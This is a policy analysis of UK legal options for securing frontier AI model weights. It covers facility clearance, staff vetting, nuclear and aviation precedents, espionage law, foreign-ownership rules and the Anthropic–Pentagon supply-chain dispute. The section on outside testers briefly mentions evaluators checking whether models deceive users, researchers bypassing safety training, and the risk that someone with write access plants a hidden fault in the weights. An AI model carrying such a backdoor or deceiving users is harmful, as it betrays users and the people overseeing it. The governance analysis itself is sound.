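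This reply is convincing for vetting. UKSV could probably handle a few hundred applicants from each leading lab, and they could apply as soon as the government had decided who would sponsor them and on what legal basis. Labs could also use the existing guidance for company security controllers instead of inventing their own procedures.

The advantage is smaller for sites. ISAC would have to learn how to assess large AI systems while still expanding beyond defence suppliers. A familiar accreditation scheme would not speed up the slowest parts of IFP's plan, the secure data centres and tamper-resistant chips, because the defence sector does not have them in a form that labs could simply adopt.

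The American experience is also a reason not to assume that building on an existing scheme saves time. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, described Congress as "following a familiar playbook" when it extended defence supply-chain rules to AI. Seven months after the act became law, the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC, the scheme that was supposed to implement the new rules, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The comparison is imperfect, since CMMC was still new and FSC has been in use for decades. But a lab regime built on FSC would similarly be exposed to changes made for ordinary defence suppliers, who would greatly outnumber the labs.

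## The case for separate security rules for AI developers

A third view is that labs may need binding security standards, but that clearance is the wrong way to impose them. On this view, a lab's duties should depend on how dangerous its models are rather than on who its customers are. The most detailed account of possible rules is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report about the United States. The report sets out several options without choosing one, and it does not argue against clearance. But its comparison of clearance with the security rules of other dangerous industries supplies most of the evidence for separate rules.

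### Chemical plants and defence contractors

RAND's cases include the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the American counterpart of FSC. NISP governs contractors that hold classified information, and its purpose is to let the government share secrets with private companies safely. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes like this one differ in purpose from most of the others, which try to correct companies' failure to protect each other or outsiders. Electricity companies and card-payment firms adopted common standards because one careless member could endanger the rest. The rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors exist because an accident or attack would mostly hurt outsiders, so the owners would spend too little on preventing it.

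If the lab that adapts its model to find military vehicles lost its contract tomorrow, its duties under FSC would soon end, but its original weights would be just as useful to a thief. The fear about stolen model weights resembles the fear about chemical plants. American rules for that industry applied to a plant because it held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals, and they applied for as long as it held them.

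A contractor that does not depend on government work can also leave NISP if it finds the rules too burdensome, whereas the owner of a nuclear power station cannot operate it without a licence.

### What RAND learned from other industries

The RAND team looked for regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether they were voluntary. All had to apply mainly to private organisations in the United States. The report gives the total as seven but lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two sets of rules for defence contractors.

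The team also interviewed 17 federal officials, people in the AI industry and cyber security experts, mostly to learn where labs struggled and how the government could help. Few interviewees were current lab employees, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration in early 2025. A more serious limit is that companies publish little about how secure they are, so the team could compare how well firms followed the rules but could not establish which rules gave the best security.

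The main choice in setting standards is whether to tell companies exactly what to do or what to achieve. A security manager told the researchers that NISP's precise instructions were easy to understand and follow. Others found such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies meet the listed requirements and assume they are safe. Requiring a fence makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus, for example, but requiring control over who enters the building works well. With the second kind of rule, though, someone has to judge whether the university's plan is good enough, which takes time and skill.

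Standards also go out of date. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cyber security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. An equally slow regulator of AI labs would be checking defences against outdated attacks.

The report's clearest findings are on inspection. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also let contractors certify their own cyber security, and auditors who checked some of them in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity.

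A regulator needs enough inspectors as well as legal powers. The health department's rules cover more than a million organisations, but its team of investigators shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60 people. Frontier labs would be easier to cover because there are so few. It would probably be harder to hire inspectors who understood the labs' systems as well as the labs did.

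Regulators in these industries rarely punish companies. They usually set a deadline to fix the fault, and keep fines, public exposure and the loss of a licence or contract for serious or repeated failures. The deadline still has to be backed by the threat of penalties. For many years the electricity industry ran its own voluntary standards, and some companies did not fully follow them. The industry body asked the US Congress for the power to impose penalties and received it in 2005.

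Rules set by statute can still lapse. The law behind the chemical-plant programme expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce the programme.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to outline three possible regimes for AI and a looser fourth option. The security ratings in the table are their judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Who must comply | How anyone checks | What happens after a failure | Expected security |
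|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Inspections, simulated attacks by government teams, incident reports within 72 hours | Deadlines, fines, a halt to training or deployment, publicity | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs whose models federal agencies use | Accredited outside assessors, regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
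| Industry certification | Labs that choose to join | Outside auditors, a public register | Loss of the certificate, publicity | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | The government offers test attacks, intelligence and help with vetting | Nothing | Low |

Only the first option would make a lab's duties fully independent of who its customers are, and it would need an Act of Congress. A lab would register each model and report how much computation its training used. In the report's illustrative figures, a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would be in the top tier. Its developer would have to write a plan for keeping out foreign states, and government teams would test the defences. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, perhaps up to a cap of 2% of the lab's annual revenue.

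The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A smaller model trained to find software flaws might be more useful to a hostile state than a larger one trained for general conversation. A British regulator could judge the danger more accurately by asking AISI to test what each model can do. However, nobody can test a model properly until much of its training is over, and the weights need protection before then. A sensible rule might use computation to decide which developers must prepare defences, then use test results to decide which of them must strengthen those defences.

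The performance standards in the first option generally aim at SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, one level short of full protection against the most capable states. The second option would require the equivalent of SL5, but only from the few labs whose government work involved a model handling Secret or Top Secret data. Although its standard is lower, the report rates the first option higher for security, mainly because no high-risk developer could stay outside it. Anyone who wants separate rules on the grounds that model weights are as dangerous as a weapon should probably want a higher standard than the report proposes.

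Separate rules could still include vetting. The report describes three ways for the American government to check lab employees who do no classified work:

- It could give full clearances to people in sensitive posts, but only if they were US citizens.
- It could run background checks without granting a clearance. These might include foreign nationals, though officials would need new legal powers.
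- It could compare names with security databases and tell the lab only whether each person had passed.

The third method, used by the chemical industry, identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to plants. Britain has its own precedents for vetting required by law, such as in civil nuclear power. Supporters of separate rules can therefore keep the state's checks on people and reject only the requirement for a classified contract.

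### Access for outside testers

Labs also give people they do not employ access to their models. Independent evaluators test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or deceives its users. Seeing more of its workings helps them test it better, but also increases what they could steal or damage.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to address this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier labs. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and excludes access by regulators.

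The paper divides access into three levels. At the lowest, an evaluator can only ask the model questions and read the answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings or can train it further on their own data. At the highest, they have the weights, the training data and the developer's documents. The paper also rates the risks of each kind of access. It rates the risk of theft as medium for someone who can only ask questions, because they might train an imitation on the answers, and high for someone who can read the weights. Someone who can change the weights might plant a hidden fault.

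The paper suggests controls for each risk. Evaluators could study weights inside a computing environment that lets nothing out. Forgotten accounts and stolen passwords make almost every other risk worse, so evaluators' passwords could expire automatically when the work ended. Contracts could require evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous ability they find within a set number of hours.

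These gradings fit AI better than the government's three tiers. The GSCP classifies information by how much harm a leak would do, and vetting assesses whether a person is trustworthy, but neither determines whether that person should be able to copy a model, alter it or only query it. The RUSI paper still includes screening of evaluators as one of many controls.

Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and governments to agree on terms for levels of access, then on standards for granting and withdrawing it, and to revise both as they learn from real incidents. They acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Their ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and they expect others to change the ratings. The paper proposes no regulator or penalties, so it is better suited to contributing to a set of rules than to replacing one.

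### What secrecy would cost

The second argument for separate rules concerns openness. If the government classified a frontier model, a university team that found a way to bypass its safety training could ask only researchers with security clearance to repeat the test, and few of the people best able to spot a mistake would have clearance.

Secrecy would also prevent regulators from publicising violations, a tool that RAND found in other industries. The American nuclear regulator publishes violations and fines on its website, and the health department keeps a public list of large data breaches that people in the industry call the "wall of shame". A company that depends on public trust may fear such a list more than a fine. The Ministry of Defence treats even the fact that a company has FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. If nuclear regulators can name a plant that broke the rules without helping a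 saboteur, an AI regulator could probably do the same for a lab.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Hurel, describes how the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer because separating out the foreign nationals would have been difficult. The interruption was temporary and the order was an export control, so the case proves little about clearance, but it does show how a sudden nationality restriction can affect a lab's research.

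Hurel accepts that governments may need to see models before the public does, but objects to rules that outsiders cannot read. A White House order issued earlier that month had arranged voluntary early government access to models that met a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models under a published law. Separate rules like the EU's would let a lab, a researcher or a foreign government see what the state could ask for.

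### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A lab that needs a department's approval may also find it harder to refuse that department's other demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of this concern so far, although it did not begin over clearance or stolen model weights.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the 26th, according to the appeals court's opinion,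 as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government did far more than end a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. Hegseth used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company had to fight in two courts.

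Anthropic won one of its two challenges and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the first designation, calling the government's evidence "slim" in her order. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process, MeriTalk reported, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, the same two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might be enough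 to justify the designation. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

That reasoning could apply to any frontier lab, since nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. Anthropic made a related point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

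The case was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it up, because in three major cases since 2018 that court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a report from a July hearing, a defence bill then before Congress would forbid the government to designate an American company for declining contract terms.

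The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. An army that has built a model into its planning cannot easily replace it in the middle of a war. This is a reason to buy from another supplier, as Lin's ruling allowed, but a much weaker reason to stop an unrelated contractor from using Claude to write its invoices.

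### How much of this applies to Britain

Some of the conditions for a similar dispute exist in the UK. ISAC can refuse a company FSC without giving reasons, and the government can withdraw IPSA without an appeal. Ministers can also exclude a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds under the Procurement Act 2023. If a department disliked a lab's terms of use, officials could in theory make the lab's clearance slow or difficult. There is no public record of a British department doing this to an AI lab, though the secrecy around FSC would make such a case hard to notice.

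The two American rulings are of little help in predicting how a British court would decide. Lin relied on the US Constitution's protection of free speech and due process, and the Washington court interpreted an American procurement statute. A British court would ask whether the minister had acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and might hear some of the evidence in secret.

The balance of power would also be different. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the loss of an enormous market, including all the companies that supply the American military. A British department has much less business to withhold, and it might need a lab's model more than the lab needs the contract.

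The case is also weaker support for separate rules than it looks. If the United States had already had an independent AI security regulator, the Pentagon would still have been Anthropic's customer and could still have used its procurement powers. The regulator would only have kept the dispute from affecting who inspected Anthropic's data centres. RAND's proposed regulator could also halt a lab's training runs, which is a more threatening power than any FSC sponsor has, and a government determined to punish a lab might want to use it.

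Published criteria, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal are ordinary legal limits that would protect the lab. Parliament could attach these to a new regulator more easily than the Ministry of Defence could add them to a scheme built for handling secrets. Hurel makes a similar argument for common standards of access. Without such standards, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and a lab already in trouble has little power to refuse.

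### Speed, force and confinement

The most practical objection to new rules is that they take years to make. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the American electricity industry set up a voluntary standards body. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after a larger blackout in 2003. AI labs have had no comparable disaster to make lawmakers act sooner.

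Parliament could move faster than that, but an Act would not help much until somebody had written the technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with the leading security standards and found that several, including monitoring how people interact with the weights and vetting investors, had no detailed standard. A new regulator would have to fill these gaps first, and ISAC would face the same gaps if it inspected a lab's commercial systems.

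Hurel's answer is to work in stages, with minimum rules on disclosure and shared terms for access now, and formal standards later. The government could also put interim security conditions in its contracts with labs, as RAND's second option proposes. That option could start sooner than RAND's first because it uses existing purchasing rules. However, it would not cover labs without government contracts, a gap that separate rules are meant to close.

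Voluntary standards would be quicker still, but their record is poor. DSIT's memoranda with three frontier labs have no legal force and do not cover protecting weights. Even if the labs promised to protect them, the audits of American hospitals and defence contractors suggest that some would fall short without noticing. Voluntary standards are more useful as a draft of binding ones. The electricity industry wrote its own rules, which the government later approved and enforced, so companies had years to learn what was practical before the rules became binding.

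A defender of clearance can also answer the argument about openness by pointing out that Britain's present arrangement confines secrecy to the lab's cleared room. Officials can also share warnings from classified intelligence with people who lack clearance, after removing the details that would expose a source. The argument about openness is much stronger against proposals to secure whole labs like defence contractors.

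British law already imposes security duties on some services, such as energy, transport and water, because the public depends on them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended these duties to large data centres, whoever their customers were. It did not list AI developers as a separate category. A lab that trained its models in a British data centre would benefit from the operator's better defences, but the duties would fall on the operator, and the lab could still leave its own staff accounts and internal software badly protected.

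## Whether the scheme could cover models the government does not own

Facility Security Clearance (FSC) cannot currently cover a model that a lab trained for its own business. A department has no grounds to sponsor the lab on the basis of that model, and the classification policy does not apply to the model's weights because they did not come from government work.

If a minister nevertheless declared the original weights behind the military-vehicle project SECRET, the declaration alone would not bind the lab, because no contract or Act of Parliament would require it to obey. The lab could leave the weights in its rented American data centre and let uncleared staff keep using them. Officials could stop buying from the lab but could not send in an inspector.

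To gain control over the weights, the government would have to write the duty into a contract, bring the model into classified work, or ask Parliament for a new law.

### Conditions in a government contract

A department can ask a supplier for more than the standard controls. Under Cabinet Office guidance, it must tell bidders before they tender, and the extra controls must be proportionate and reflect how much risk the department will tolerate. The guidance concerns government information, but a department would probably need a similar justification for requiring a lab to also protect the lab's commercial weights. The Ministry of Defence could argue that an enemy with a copy of the original model could look for its weaknesses before facing the adapted version. A department that used the model to summarise letters from the public would have a weaker case.

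Such a condition might resemble DEFCON 659, an older standard clause for SECRET work. According to the UK Government's *Contractual Process* (2018), the clause allows officials to enter and inspect, at any time, any premises the contractor uses in connection with the contract. The contractor must report every security failure as soon as it becomes apparent, and the department may end the contract immediately after a breach.

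Applying that clause unchanged to commercial weights would be a mistake. It protects "Secret Matter", which means anything connected with the contract that the department designates in writing as SECRET or TOP SECRET. A department might argue that the original weights are connected with the contract because the engineers use them to do the work. The lab would then need written permission before anyone who was not a British citizen, or anyone outside the company, could access the weights. It would also have to hand them over on request, and the department could keep them. No lab could run a commercial business on those terms, so a department would need a new clause that required strong protection without treating the weights as a state secret.

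A lab could legally reject the clause. The department would then have to drop the condition, buy from someone else or do without the model. It would have more bargaining power if every department insisted on the same condition, but a frontier lab could still refuse.

The clause would be harder to enforce after the contract ended. It could continue to apply, as the ban on disclosure in DEFCON 659 does, but the Ministry of Defence could no longer threaten to cancel the work. It would have to sue, and damages for breach of contract normally compensate the claimant's own losses. If criminals used a stolen model to attack private companies, the ministry might have lost very little. The contract could set a sum for the lab to pay if it breached the clause, and an English court would enforce this unless the sum was out of all proportion to the interest the clause protected.

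The clause would also bind only the company that signed it, so an American parent that held the weights would have to sign too.

### Classified data and commissioned models

The government could instead pay a lab to train a new model from scratch. The lab would produce the weights under contract, and the department could classify them if their loss would do enough harm. This is realistic for a small, specialised model. A frontier model would cost far more, and if it were SECRET, the lab could not recover any of that cost by selling it to the public.

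Supplying classified data for an existing model is cheaper, but brings only the adapted copy into the scheme. A department that wanted control of the commercial model might consider adding a little SECRET material to its training data, which would make the whole model SECRET. The lab would have good reason to refuse, because it could no longer sell the model. If officials supplied the material only to gain power over the lab, the lab could ask a court to rule that they had acted for an improper purpose.

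Classified testing could bring a commercial model into scope by accident. Suppose the Ministry of Defence tests one under a SECRET contract and finds that it can explain how to defeat a warship's radar. That finding is SECRET, and DEFCON 659 extends Secret Matter to "anything which contains or may reveal that matter". Anyone with the weights could repeat the test and get the same answer, so the clause, read literally, would cover the weights on the lab's own servers.

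A court would probably hesitate to find that a testing contract had turned a product with millions of users into a state secret. A careful lab would still ask for a clause excluding its existing models. The ministry might resist, because if testing revealed something serious enough, it would have good reason to want those models' weights guarded.

### Nuclear companies and their security plans

Parliament can impose security duties on a company that has no contract with the government, and has done so for civil nuclear power. The *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* apply to companies because they run nuclear sites or hold certain materials, equipment or information. Ministers made the regulations under two Acts of Parliament.

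The company responsible for a site must write a security plan and get the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to approve it. The plan covers the guards, the nuclear material, the equipment and software used with it, and any sensitive information on the premises. ONR can demand changes before it approves the plan. It can later order the company to adopt particular measures or to show that the plan is still adequate.

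The company must fill the posts named in the plan with people who have passed an assessment of their character and integrity, under a process that ONR has approved. It must report any theft, attempted theft, break-in or leak within 24 hours of learning about it. Building work needs its own temporary security plan, unless ONR has already said the work is unlikely to affect security.

Breaking these rules is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A court can convict a company even if nothing has been stolen. usecure's *Cybersecurity Compliance Standards for the UK Nuclear Energy Sector* describes a £332,500 fine for a company that had not followed its own approved plan for cyber security and sensitive information. A fine of that size would be trivial for a frontier lab, so Parliament would need to set much higher ones for AI.

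The regulations cover companies that work on uranium enrichment and hold enrichment software in the UK, even away from a nuclear site. Like model weights, this software may belong to a private company, and a thief can copy it without taking the original. The holder must do what is necessary to minimise the risk of theft, follow ONR's directions and report incidents within 24 hours.

Nuclear law also gives a security classification the legal force that the Government Security Classifications Policy lacks. In October 2024 Hunt, then an energy minister, specified which information about civil nuclear sites needed protection in the interests of national security, partly by reference to ONR's own classification rules (Hunt, 2024, *Notice to the ONR under Section 71 of the Energy Act 2013*). A private company cannot ignore such a classification, because the regulations attach duties to the information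 and penalise breaches of those duties.

### Airport staff and the Accreditation Check

Aviation is a simpler precedent for vetting. The Accreditation Check is a form of national security vetting for people who work in the secure areas of airports and for some other aviation staff. A baggage handler who never sees a classified document still needs it because he could put a bomb on an aircraft. UKSV carries out the check, which includes a search of criminal records and MI5's records.

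The same reasoning would justify vetting an engineer who could copy a frontier model's weights. Parliament would have to specify which jobs needed the check and who could sponsor applicants, but UKSV would not need a classified contract to vet those applicants.

| | Defence supplier with FSC | Civil nuclear company | Airport or airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the rules apply | It needs to hold classified material for a contract | It runs a nuclear site or holds sensitive material or information | It operates in civil aviation |
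| Who approves | ISAC approves the site, and UKSV usually vets staff | ONR approves the security plan and the process for assessing staff | The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) approves security programmes, and UKSV vets staff |
| Who inspects | ISAC | ONR | CAA |
| Main penalties | Loss of the contract or FSC; prosecution in serious cases | Fines, or up to two years in prison | Enforcement by the CAA; prosecution for disobeying a security direction |

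### What a law for AI labs could copy

Neither precedent gives ministers power over AI labs. Parliament would have to pass an Act that defined the models it covered and appointed a regulator, and ministers could then fill in the details through regulations.

The definition would be harder to write than the nuclear one, which relies partly on weight. A site with more than 500 grams of most kinds of unirradiated plutonium is in the strictest category, and one with between 15 and 500 grams is in a lower category. A model's danger does not rise as predictably with any single measure. The regulator would also need to decide who was responsible for the model's weights when one company trained it and another owned the data centre. The nuclear regulations usually make the holder of the site licence responsible, but AI labs have no such licence.

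The nuclear regulations apply to acts abroad only if they are committed by a "United Kingdom person", as defined in the Energy Act 2013. A similar AI law could protect copies of the weights in Britain, but would have much less effect on an American parent company that kept the original in California.

Under the regulations, a foreign ship carrying nuclear material must meet certain security obligations to enter a British port. Parliament could likewise require a foreign lab to meet a security standard before it ran its model in a British data centre or sold access to British customers. British inspectors would have no automatic right to enter a lab's buildings in California, so the regulator would probably have to rely on outside auditors. The lab might also give up the British market rather than comply.

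### Government contractors under the Official Secrets Act

Accreditation is separate from the criminal law, which applies to people whether or not their employer has FSC. However, the main secrecy offences still depend on work for the government.

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* defines a government contractor as anyone outside government who provides goods or services for ministers, the civil service, the armed forces or the police, or whose job is to help provide them. The definition does not require security clearance, so an engineer at a lab that builds an unclassified assistant for a government website is as much a government contractor as a colleague who works in the SECRET room.

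But the Act protects only information that contractors hold because of their government work. A contractor commits an offence by disclosing such information without authority if it concerns defence, intelligence or international relations and the disclosure causes damage or is likely to. For defence, damage includes harm to the armed forces' ability to do their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

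The SECRET satellite images and the test report would meet this description. The original weights would not, because the lab had them before it worked for the ministry.

Contractors who hold a document that it would be a crime to disclose must take reasonable care of it and obey official instructions to return or destroy it. Failing to do so is a lesser offence that can lead to three months in prison. These duties are the closest the Act comes to a security standard, and they too apply only to material from government work.

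If an engineer's work is connected with the intelligence services, a minister can put her under a stricter rule by serving her with a written notice, which lasts for five years at a time. She then commits an offence if she discloses, without authorisation, anything about intelligence that she learned through that work, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the disclosure caused damage.

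The Act has limited reach abroad. A British engineer who leaked the test report in San Francisco could face prosecution in the UK, but an American colleague who did the same generally could not. The offence of careless handling does not apply abroad, even to British citizens. A department that lets SECRET material leave the country therefore has to rely mainly on the contract and the other country's law.

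### Theft for a foreign power

The *National Security Act 2023* protects commercial weights much better, because its main espionage offences do not require the stolen information to come from the government. Its definition of a trade secret fits model weights almost exactly. The information must not be generally known to experts in the field, must have commercial value that would suffer if they knew it, and must be something a company could reasonably be expected to protect, even if the company's actual security was poor.

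Anyone who obtains, copies or discloses a trade secret without permission commits an offence if the "foreign power condition" is met and they know, or should know, that they lack permission. The maximum sentence is 14 years. According to the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the condition covers acts for a foreign power and acts intended to benefit one. The Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation points out that it requires no contact with the foreign power. An engineer who copied a model's weights in the hope of pleasing a foreign government could therefore commit the offence without speaking to any of its officials.

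If the theft takes place entirely abroad, the offence applies only when a "UK person" possesses or controls the trade secret. The term includes British companies and people who live in the UK. Weights that a London company keeps on an American server would be covered, but weights that only its American parent controls would not.

The Act has a separate offence for "protected information", with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Protected information is information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The thief must also act for a purpose that they know, or should know, is prejudicial to those interests, and the foreign power condition must be met. The information does not need a SECRET marking or a British owner, even if the theft happens abroad.

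It is uncertain whether commercial weights count as protected information. A lab that restricts access only to keep competitors out is not doing so to protect the country. Prosecutors could reply that anyone would expect access to a model capable of serious cyberattacks to be restricted for the country's sake as well. A contract or an Act that required the lab to guard the weights for national security reasons would make that argument much stronger, and so could expose anyone who stole them to heavier penalties.

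Parliament widened both offences in July 2026 by passing the National Security (State Threats) Act (Freshfields, 2026). They now also cover acts for a body that the government has designated because of its involvement in hostile state activity. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) lists the first three designated bodies, including Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. If the government designated a company that a foreign state used as a front for espionage, prosecutors could prove a thief's link to the company instead of a link to the state.

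### Labs as prohibited places

The National Security Act also protects "prohibited places", which include some private buildings. Any building, or part of one, qualifies automatically if people use it to develop equipment or capabilities for British or foreign armed forces. The London room where engineers adapt the military-vehicle model is probably a prohibited place already, whether or not it has FSC.

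A person who enters, inspects or approaches a prohibited place for a purpose prejudicial to the UK can go to prison for up to 14 years. Unauthorised entry is a lesser offence that does not require such a purpose. Neither offence requires prosecutors to show a link to a foreign power. Both cover access by "electronic or remote means", which might include hacking into a site's computers.

A Secretary of State can designate further sites by regulation if they reasonably consider it necessary for the safety or interests of the UK. They must take into account the site's purpose and the information and technology it holds. The owner need not have a government contract or agree to the designation. A minister could therefore designate a data centre that held frontier model weights, without a new Act.

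Ministers have already used the power for commercial sites. The *National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023* designated licensed nuclear sites and some other buildings and ships. According to the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Sixth Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), these regulations followed the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless Parliament votes them down. The *National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* designated a single site under the same power.

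Designation would be much quicker than a new licensing law, but it would place no security duties on the lab. It would mostly affect intruders, and probably protesters. The Scottish Activist Legal Project's *National Security Act 2023 Guide* (2026) describes two activists who blocked the entrance to a Leonardo arms factory in Edinburgh in 2025, were charged with the lesser offence and received £250 fines. Police can also order people to leave the area next to a prohibited place if they reasonably believe this is necessary to protect the UK. Protesters outside AI companies could face the same restrictions.

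### Protection without clearance

A lab without FSC already has considerable legal protection against foreign spies, but that protection depends heavily on who takes the weights and where they are.

| Event | Official Secrets Act 1989 | National Security Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A London engineer gives the SECRET test report to a newspaper | Probably an offence | Probably no offence, unless the engineer meant to benefit a foreign power |
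| A foreign state's hackers copy the original weights from a British company's server in London | No offence | Theft of a trade secret; perhaps also of protected information |
| The same hackers, working from abroad, copy weights that only the American parent controls from a server in California | No offence | No trade secret offence; perhaps theft of protected information |
| A London engineer copies the original weights to start a rival company | No offence | No offence, unless the engineer meant to benefit a foreign power |
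| The lab leaves the original weights badly protected | No offence | No offence |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime even if no foreign state is involved. The lab could also sue the engineer for breach of confidence and ask a court to stop the new company from using the weights. Neither remedy would help much once a foreign intelligence service had its own copy, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter hackers who never leave their own country.

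## Whether foreign-owned labs with international staff could qualify

The London offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all belong to American companies. The rules let a foreign-owned company hold Facility Security Clearance (FSC) if its British arm meets conditions on its board, its security staff and its owners' influence. People without British citizenship can often get Security Check (SC) clearance, though some will first have to live in the UK for several years. A lab could probably meet these conditions for one SECRET project, but clearing everyone with access to its model weights would be much harder.

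### The test for foreign influence

Under the Ministry of Defence's FSC policy, a supplier is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that may be contrary to the UK's national security interests. The power may be indirect and need not have been used, so a London company could be under FOCI even if its American parent has always left it alone.

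ISAC has to review five factors. The table applies them to the lab that adapts its model to find military vehicles, assuming an American parent owns its London company.

| Factor | How it might apply to the lab |
|---|---|
| Evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK | Probably a small concern with an American parent, but a larger one if a hostile state had invested in it |
| Record of enforcement action or unauthorised technology transfer | Any past breaches of export controls by the parent |
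| Type and sensitivity of the assets at the site | SECRET satellite images; more serious if the site also held TOP SECRET records |
| Nature and extent of the FOCI | Extensive, because the parent supplies the model, the computing and the money |
| Level of ownership or control by a foreign government or other party | Complete ownership by a private company |

The ministry has not published weights or a pass mark for these factors. Foreign ownership does not rule a company out, because the policy provides ways to reduce the risk. But ISAC must assess the directors "to ensure that FOCI cannot be exerted" by non-British board members or a foreign owner. Almost no wholly owned subsidiary could meet that standard if it were applied literally, since a majority shareholder can vote to remove a British company's directors. ISAC presumably accepts arrangements that make interference hard to carry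 out and easy to notice.

### Changing a board of six

At least half the directors on either the main board or a UK management board must be British and live in the UK. People without British nationality do not count towards that half, however long they have lived in the UK, and neither do Britons who live abroad. Dual nationals count if one of their nationalities is British, subject to restrictions that the policy does not list.

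If the board is evenly split by nationality, its chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or the site will hold particularly large quantities of classified material. Other departments have used a similar rule. Older guidance for the whole of government, *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities*, also set the minimum British share of the board at half.

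Suppose the lab's London company has six directors. Two are British and live in London, and four are Americans who live in California. Only a third of the board qualifies, so the company has to change the board's membership.

| Change | British residents on the board | Must the chair be British, with a casting vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one American with a British resident | 3 of 6 | Yes |
| Add two British residents | 4 of 8 | Yes |
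| Remove two Americans | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Replace two Americans with British residents | 4 of 6 | No |
| Add three British residents | 5 of 9 | No |

Adding one British resident to the board would make three of seven, which is not enough. The smallest change is to replace one American with a British resident and make a British director chair. The company could also keep its board and set up a UK management board with, say, two British and two American members and a British chair. ISAC would probably want to know that this second board had real authority over the classified work.

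Two people could fill the three security posts that only British nationals may hold, because one employee can do both controller jobs.

The policy requires a report when a foreigner is appointed to a job with influence over who works on classified projects. This would cover an American head of research in London. It would also cover a dual national in the same job, even though that person would count as British on the board. The policy does not forbid either appointment.

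### What the parent would still control

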